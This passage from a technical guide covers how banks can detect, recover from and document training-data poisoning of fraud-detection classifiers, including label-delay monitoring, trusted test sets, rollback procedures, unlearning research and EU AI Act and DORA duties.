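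A bank should be wary of the smaller reductions, because the earlier tests of filters on Italian bank data produced changes of similar size, apparently by chance. Choosing the best of several defences makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to work. If six useless defences each had an independent 50% chance of appearing to reduce theft, at least one would appear to work 98% of the time. The bank should retest the chosen defence on victims not used to choose it.

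### Questions for a vendor or a paper

A vendor's claim to stop 95% of poisoning attacks means little without answers to the questions below. The table also gives the answers for two of the most relevant published studies.

| Question | Paladini and colleagues | FraudBench |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test poison the training data? | Yes | No, it tests evasion |
| Does it split the data by date and keep retraining? | Yes | No |
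| Does it simulate late labels and customer complaints? | No | No |
| Is there a run that retrains without the poisoned examples? | No | Not applicable |
| Could a real attacker make every change? | Mostly, but it ignores account balances | Only in the strictest version, under its stated rules |
| Does the attacker adapt to the defence? | Partly | Partly, with full access to the neural network |
| How many repeats, and what spread? | Three runs, averages only | Three seeds, with the spread |
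| How many extra false alarms does the defence cause? | 13% to 83% more | Not given in its comparison of defences |
| Would a lower threshold do as well? | Not tested | Not tested |
| Do the results include frauds never caught? | Money stolen does; detection time doesn't | Not applicable |

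## Monitoring, recovering and documenting a live classifier

A defence that passes these tests can still fail on live payments, and the bank may not find out until true labels arrive. In the meantime, it has to rely on indirect evidence, and it needs a clean model to restore if that evidence suggests the defence has failed.

### What shows before the labels arrive

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), which describes the wait for labels as a blind period, lists seven indirect indicators. Each has a weakness that matters for poisoning.

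| Indicator | What the bank watches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The spread of fraud scores | Frauds that score like honest payments |
| Features | The spread of amounts, times and other inputs | A change in which payments are fraudulent |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the model is | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | Cases where two models give different answers | Errors both models learned from the same data |
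| Operations | Complaints, manual reviews, overruled decisions | Frauds too recent for anyone to report |
| Early outcomes | The first labels to arrive, used to estimate the rest | Frauds that customers report unusually late |
| Substitute labels | Rules or outside alerts used in place of true labels | Frauds designed to satisfy those sources |

The usual measure for scores and features is the *population stability index*. The bank divides the values into bands and calculates

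PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of payments in band i during a reference period and aᵢ is the share now. Financial firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant change.

The account thief would barely change the population stability index (PSI). Suppose 40,000 of the bank's two million payments score between 0.2 and 0.3, and the thief adds another 300 transfers, all in that band. The band's share of payments rises from 2% to 2.015%, which gives a PSI of about 0.000001.

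The paper tested the first three indicators on 590,540 online card payments covering 182 days. It trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days, altered the data from five later periods and checked whether the indicators differed from those for unaltered data.

| Change to the later data | Periods in which the indicators noticed |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise, plus 3% to 30% of labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
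| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, features unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The two perfect results are less impressive than they look because the noise was so strong that the measure of feature change reached 12.9 to 15.1, against an alarm level of 0.25. A thief who imitates customers would cause a far smaller change. The failure in the last row was inevitable, because none of the three indicators uses labels. A count of known frauds would have caught this particular change, since the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% by the last period, but it wouldn't catch 300 wrong labels among two million.

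### When the labels are poisoned too

Once labels arrive, a bank would normally use them to check the model, but the paper points out that poisoning corrupts these labels too. In its experiment, the model was never retrained, and its F1 score on unaltered data fell only from 0.178 in the first later period to 0.142 in the last. When frauds were relabelled as legitimate, the measured score fell from 0.162 to 0.008 over the same periods, mainly because correct alarms now counted as false ones.

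An account thief's wrong labels, by contrast, make the model look better. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 frauds, and customers report only 20 of the 100 it misses. The bank's records then show 920 frauds, so recall appears to be 900/920, or 97.8%, when it is 90%. If poisoning later cuts the number caught to 850 and customers still report a fifth of those missed, recorded recall is 850/880, or 96.6%. It has fallen by only about one percentage point, while true recall has fallen by five.

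The paper also proposes a score for how far a bank can trust its evidence:

S = A · (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with confirmed labels, F is how fresh those labels are, R is the model's measured reliability, and P is how closely current data resemble the reference data. A reduces the total if C or R is too low. In a simulation without drift, S fell from 0.51 after 30 days to 0.42 after 60 and 0.04 after 180.

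The paper therefore suggests, as a hypothesis, checking true labels at least every 30 days. This interval depends heavily on a chosen decay rate that halves freshness every 35 days. A bank should set its own interval based on its label delays and how quickly its frauds change.

### A test set the attacker can't reach

The bank needs some labels that neither a thief nor an insider can influence. It can draw several thousand past payments at random, have investigators confirm each one with the customer, and keep them all out of the retraining data. Two people who don't label everyday cases should approve any later change to these labels.

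At the example bank, where 0.3% of payments are known frauds, 5,000 random payments would include only about 15 frauds, so the bank should add a few hundred confirmed frauds from other years. Recall and the false-positive rate are still meaningful on this mixture, but precision will look far too high because fraud is much more common in it than in real payments.

A general test set can easily miss a targeted attack, so the bank's test set should include transfers like those in the threat model, such as increasingly large payments to recently added recipients. It should keep the feature values the bank computed at the time of each transfer. It also needs new cases every few months because customers' habits change. Keeping the older cases in a separate group lets the bank tell whether a model has become worse at detecting old frauds or performs poorly on new ones.

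### Comparing each model with earlier ones

Before releasing a new model, the bank should run it and the current one on the same trusted cases. Here are invented results for 400 frauds:

| | New model blocks | New model approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model blocks** | 348 | 12 |
| **Current model approves** | 6 | 34 |

The fall in recall from 90% to 88.5% isn't alarming in itself. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time. But if ten of the 12 newly approved frauds are large transfers to new recipients, someone should inspect the recent training data on such transfers before the release.

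Scores can reveal a problem before any decision changes. If the blocking threshold is 0.9 and the average score of the trusted fraud cases falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the classifier may still block most of them, but their average score is now closer to the threshold.

If a bank compares each release only with the previous model, an attacker can degrade the classifier gradually. Suppose the bank rejects any release that loses more than one percentage point of recall. Twelve fortnightly releases that each lose 0.8 points would all pass, and after six months the total loss would be 9.6 points. The bank should also compare each release with a fixed older model, allowing for the older model's age.

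A second model can help between releases if it learns from different labels. The bank could train one only on payments at least 90 days old, by which time most complaints have arrived, and run it alongside the live detector without letting it make decisions. Payments that the live model approves but the second model would block are good candidates for review. Many will reflect new habits, so disagreement alone isn't evidence of an attack.

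### Reviewing accepted payments

Random review is the only one of these checks that can find an accepted fraud nobody thought to look for, but it needs a large sample. If the bank reviews 1 in 1,000 accepted payments, the chance that it picks at least one of 100 poisoned payments is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

For two million payments, that takes 2,000 reviews, or about 333 hours at ten minutes each. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 59,000 reviews, or nearly 10,000 hours.

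Targeting the review makes it manageable. Suppose 5,000 of the accepted payments went to recently added recipients in growing amounts, and 80 of the 100 poisoned payments are among them. Reviewing 200 of the 5,000 at random gives a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned payment. The investigator may not recognise it, so they should phone the customer on a number the bank held before the recipient was added, because a message in the app might reach the thief.

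The bank should keep some reviews purely random, because a thief can avoid whatever pattern the targeted reviews look for. Random reviews also let the bank estimate how much fraud it could be missing. If 2,000 of them find no fraud, the true rate among accepted payments could still plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or 3,000 frauds in two million payments.

### Customers whose transfers keep growing

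A thief who exploits retraining takes more after each update. To detect this, the bank can total each customer's accepted payments to new recipients between one model release and the next, and look for totals that rise three times in a row.

Honest customers will often match this pattern. If the totals vary at random, four in a row have a 1 in 24 chance of being in rising order, so 60,000 customers who regularly pay new recipients would produce about 2,500 alerts. Requiring the total to at least triple over the three updates would remove many of these alerts.

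The greedy attacker simulated by Paladini and colleagues planned to raise the total by at least 75% per round, more than a fivefold increase after three rounds. But an attacker whose takings grew by only 21% per update, the lowest average weekly growth in those simulations, would not reach the limit. A bank should choose the limit by running the alert on its own simulated attacks and on a year of honest payments.

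The alert should be a fixed rule that never learns from accepted payments. It should also count all new recipients together, or the thief could avoid it by changing accounts after each update.

### Recovering from poisoning

If investigators find signs of poisoning, the bank can recover in five steps:

1. **Stop retraining.** Save copies of the current model, training data and label history before anyone corrects them. If the detector reads labelled examples when it predicts, stop adding to those too.
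2. **Restore an earlier model,** together with its threshold and feature code. Compare it with the current model on the trusted test set first, since an old model may miss so many new scams that extra blocking rules are needed.
3. **Find the first poisoned date.** Start from the confirmed frauds and search backwards for the same recipients, devices and connections.
4. **Correct the labels.** Confirmed frauds should become "fraud" examples, because deleting them would waste useful evidence. Leave doubtful cases out until someone has checked them.
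5. **Retrain and repeat the release checks,** including a test on the attacker's own most recent transfers.

The date in the third step determines which model is safe to restore. With a wait of δ days before the default label, a model trained on day T is free of an attack that began on day *t* only if

T < t + δ

Suppose the bank retrains on days 14, 28 and 42, waits seven days before using a payment for training, and the attack's first fraud was on day 3. The day-14 model was trained on that fraud, so the bank has to restore the model from before the attack. If investigators found no fraud earlier than day 10, they would restore the day-14 model by mistake. If an insider changed a label, the relevant date is when the label changed, which may be long after the payment.

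After restoring the model, the bank must also recompute the aggregated features, because the customers' histories still contain the accepted frauds. It should rehearse the whole procedure, because a saved model may not run with the bank's current software.

### Tracing and unlearning

*Tracing* works backwards from a wrong decision to the training examples that caused it. A simple method is to retrain the classifier without one suspicious group of examples at a time. If a fraudulent transfer has a fraud score of 0.2 with the full data, 0.2 without the payments to recipient A and 0.6 without those to recipient B, the payments to B probably contain the cause. This method requires many retrainings and can miss poison spread over several groups, because removing any one of them may barely change the score.

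*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) automated a similar search for neural networks. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model and repeatedly discards the benign groups. Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It has to start from a known misclassification, so a bank that hasn't noticed any fraud can't use it. The experiments also didn't cover tree-based models, which most fraud detectors use.

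*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the whole model. If the bank uses the voting defence with payments grouped by customer, it can do this exactly by retraining only the models trained on the thirty compromised accounts, which are at most 30 of the 100. If the bank had assigned payments to models at random instead, the thief's 300 transfers would affect about 95 models, and unlearning would save almost no retraining.

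Other methods adjust the existing model's weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that they failed to remove the effects of various targeted and general attacks on image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. The researchers also specified which examples to forget, whereas a bank would first have to identify them.

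A bank has little reason to take that risk, since it already retrains its detector regularly and could retrain it on corrected data. Approximate unlearning makes more sense for a very large model that is too expensive to rebuild, but the bank should still rerun the attack afterwards to see whether it works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act mentions data poisoning by name only in its rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must include, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on their training data. The article therefore covers recovery as well as prevention. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly covers an account thief and applies less clearly to an employee who labels cases, but a threat model should include both.

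Another paragraph of the article covers systems that keep learning in use and whose outputs may influence their later inputs. Retraining a model on payments that the last model approved creates the same loop, more slowly. The paragraph may therefore be relevant even to banks that don't let a model learn by itself, which was true of all 13 banks in the ECB's workshops.

Whether a model is high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness unless they are used to detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission reads this exception narrowly and requires fraud detection to be the system's main purpose.

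| Model | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes |
| Detector whose main purpose is to find financial fraud | Generally no |
| Money-laundering checks | Not covered by the fraud exception, but often outside the credit-scoring category anyway |
| Risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance | Yes |
| Insurance claims management only | No |

Life and health insurance has no matching fraud exception. The law firm William Fry explains in *High risk AI in financial services* that a pricing system stays high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud function is really a separate system. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission warns that the examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

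The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules for credit and insurance from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A private firm's system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amended article doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as such a change, so a lender's existing model may not stay exempt.

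A legal summary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, lists the duties of a high-risk system's provider, which can be a lender that builds its own model. The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe the evidence in the right-hand column below, but that evidence would help a lender show that it had considered poisoning.

| Duty | Evidence about poisoning |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The attacker's objective, access and budget, and how likely the attack is |
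| Data quality and governance | Who supplied each value, what set each label, and later changes |
| Technical documentation | The retraining schedule and the simulation results, including runs without poisoned examples |
| Automatic logs | The model version, score and threshold behind each decision |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Release comparisons and the results of rollback rehearsals |

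Before using a model to assess creditworthiness or price insurance, the firm deploying it must also assess the model's effect on people's fundamental rights. That assessment should cover poisoning if an attack could make the model reject a particular group of honest applicants.

### What financial supervisors expect

A fraud detector that is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules still falls under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks and insurers. DORA requires these firms to keep backups, plan how to restore their systems and record incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds detailed standards for managing technology risk, with a simplified framework for some firms. A bank can therefore include its saved models and rollback procedure in plans it already has to maintain, and treat a poisoned model as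 an incident even if every computer is working normally.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, calls for ongoing validation, including a comparison of predictions with outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that SR 11-7 doesn't define what evidence is adequate when outcomes arrive late. A US bank should check which guidance its supervisor currently applies. At each validation, it should also record how many labels were still missing and which of the others were assigned by a person rather than a default rule.
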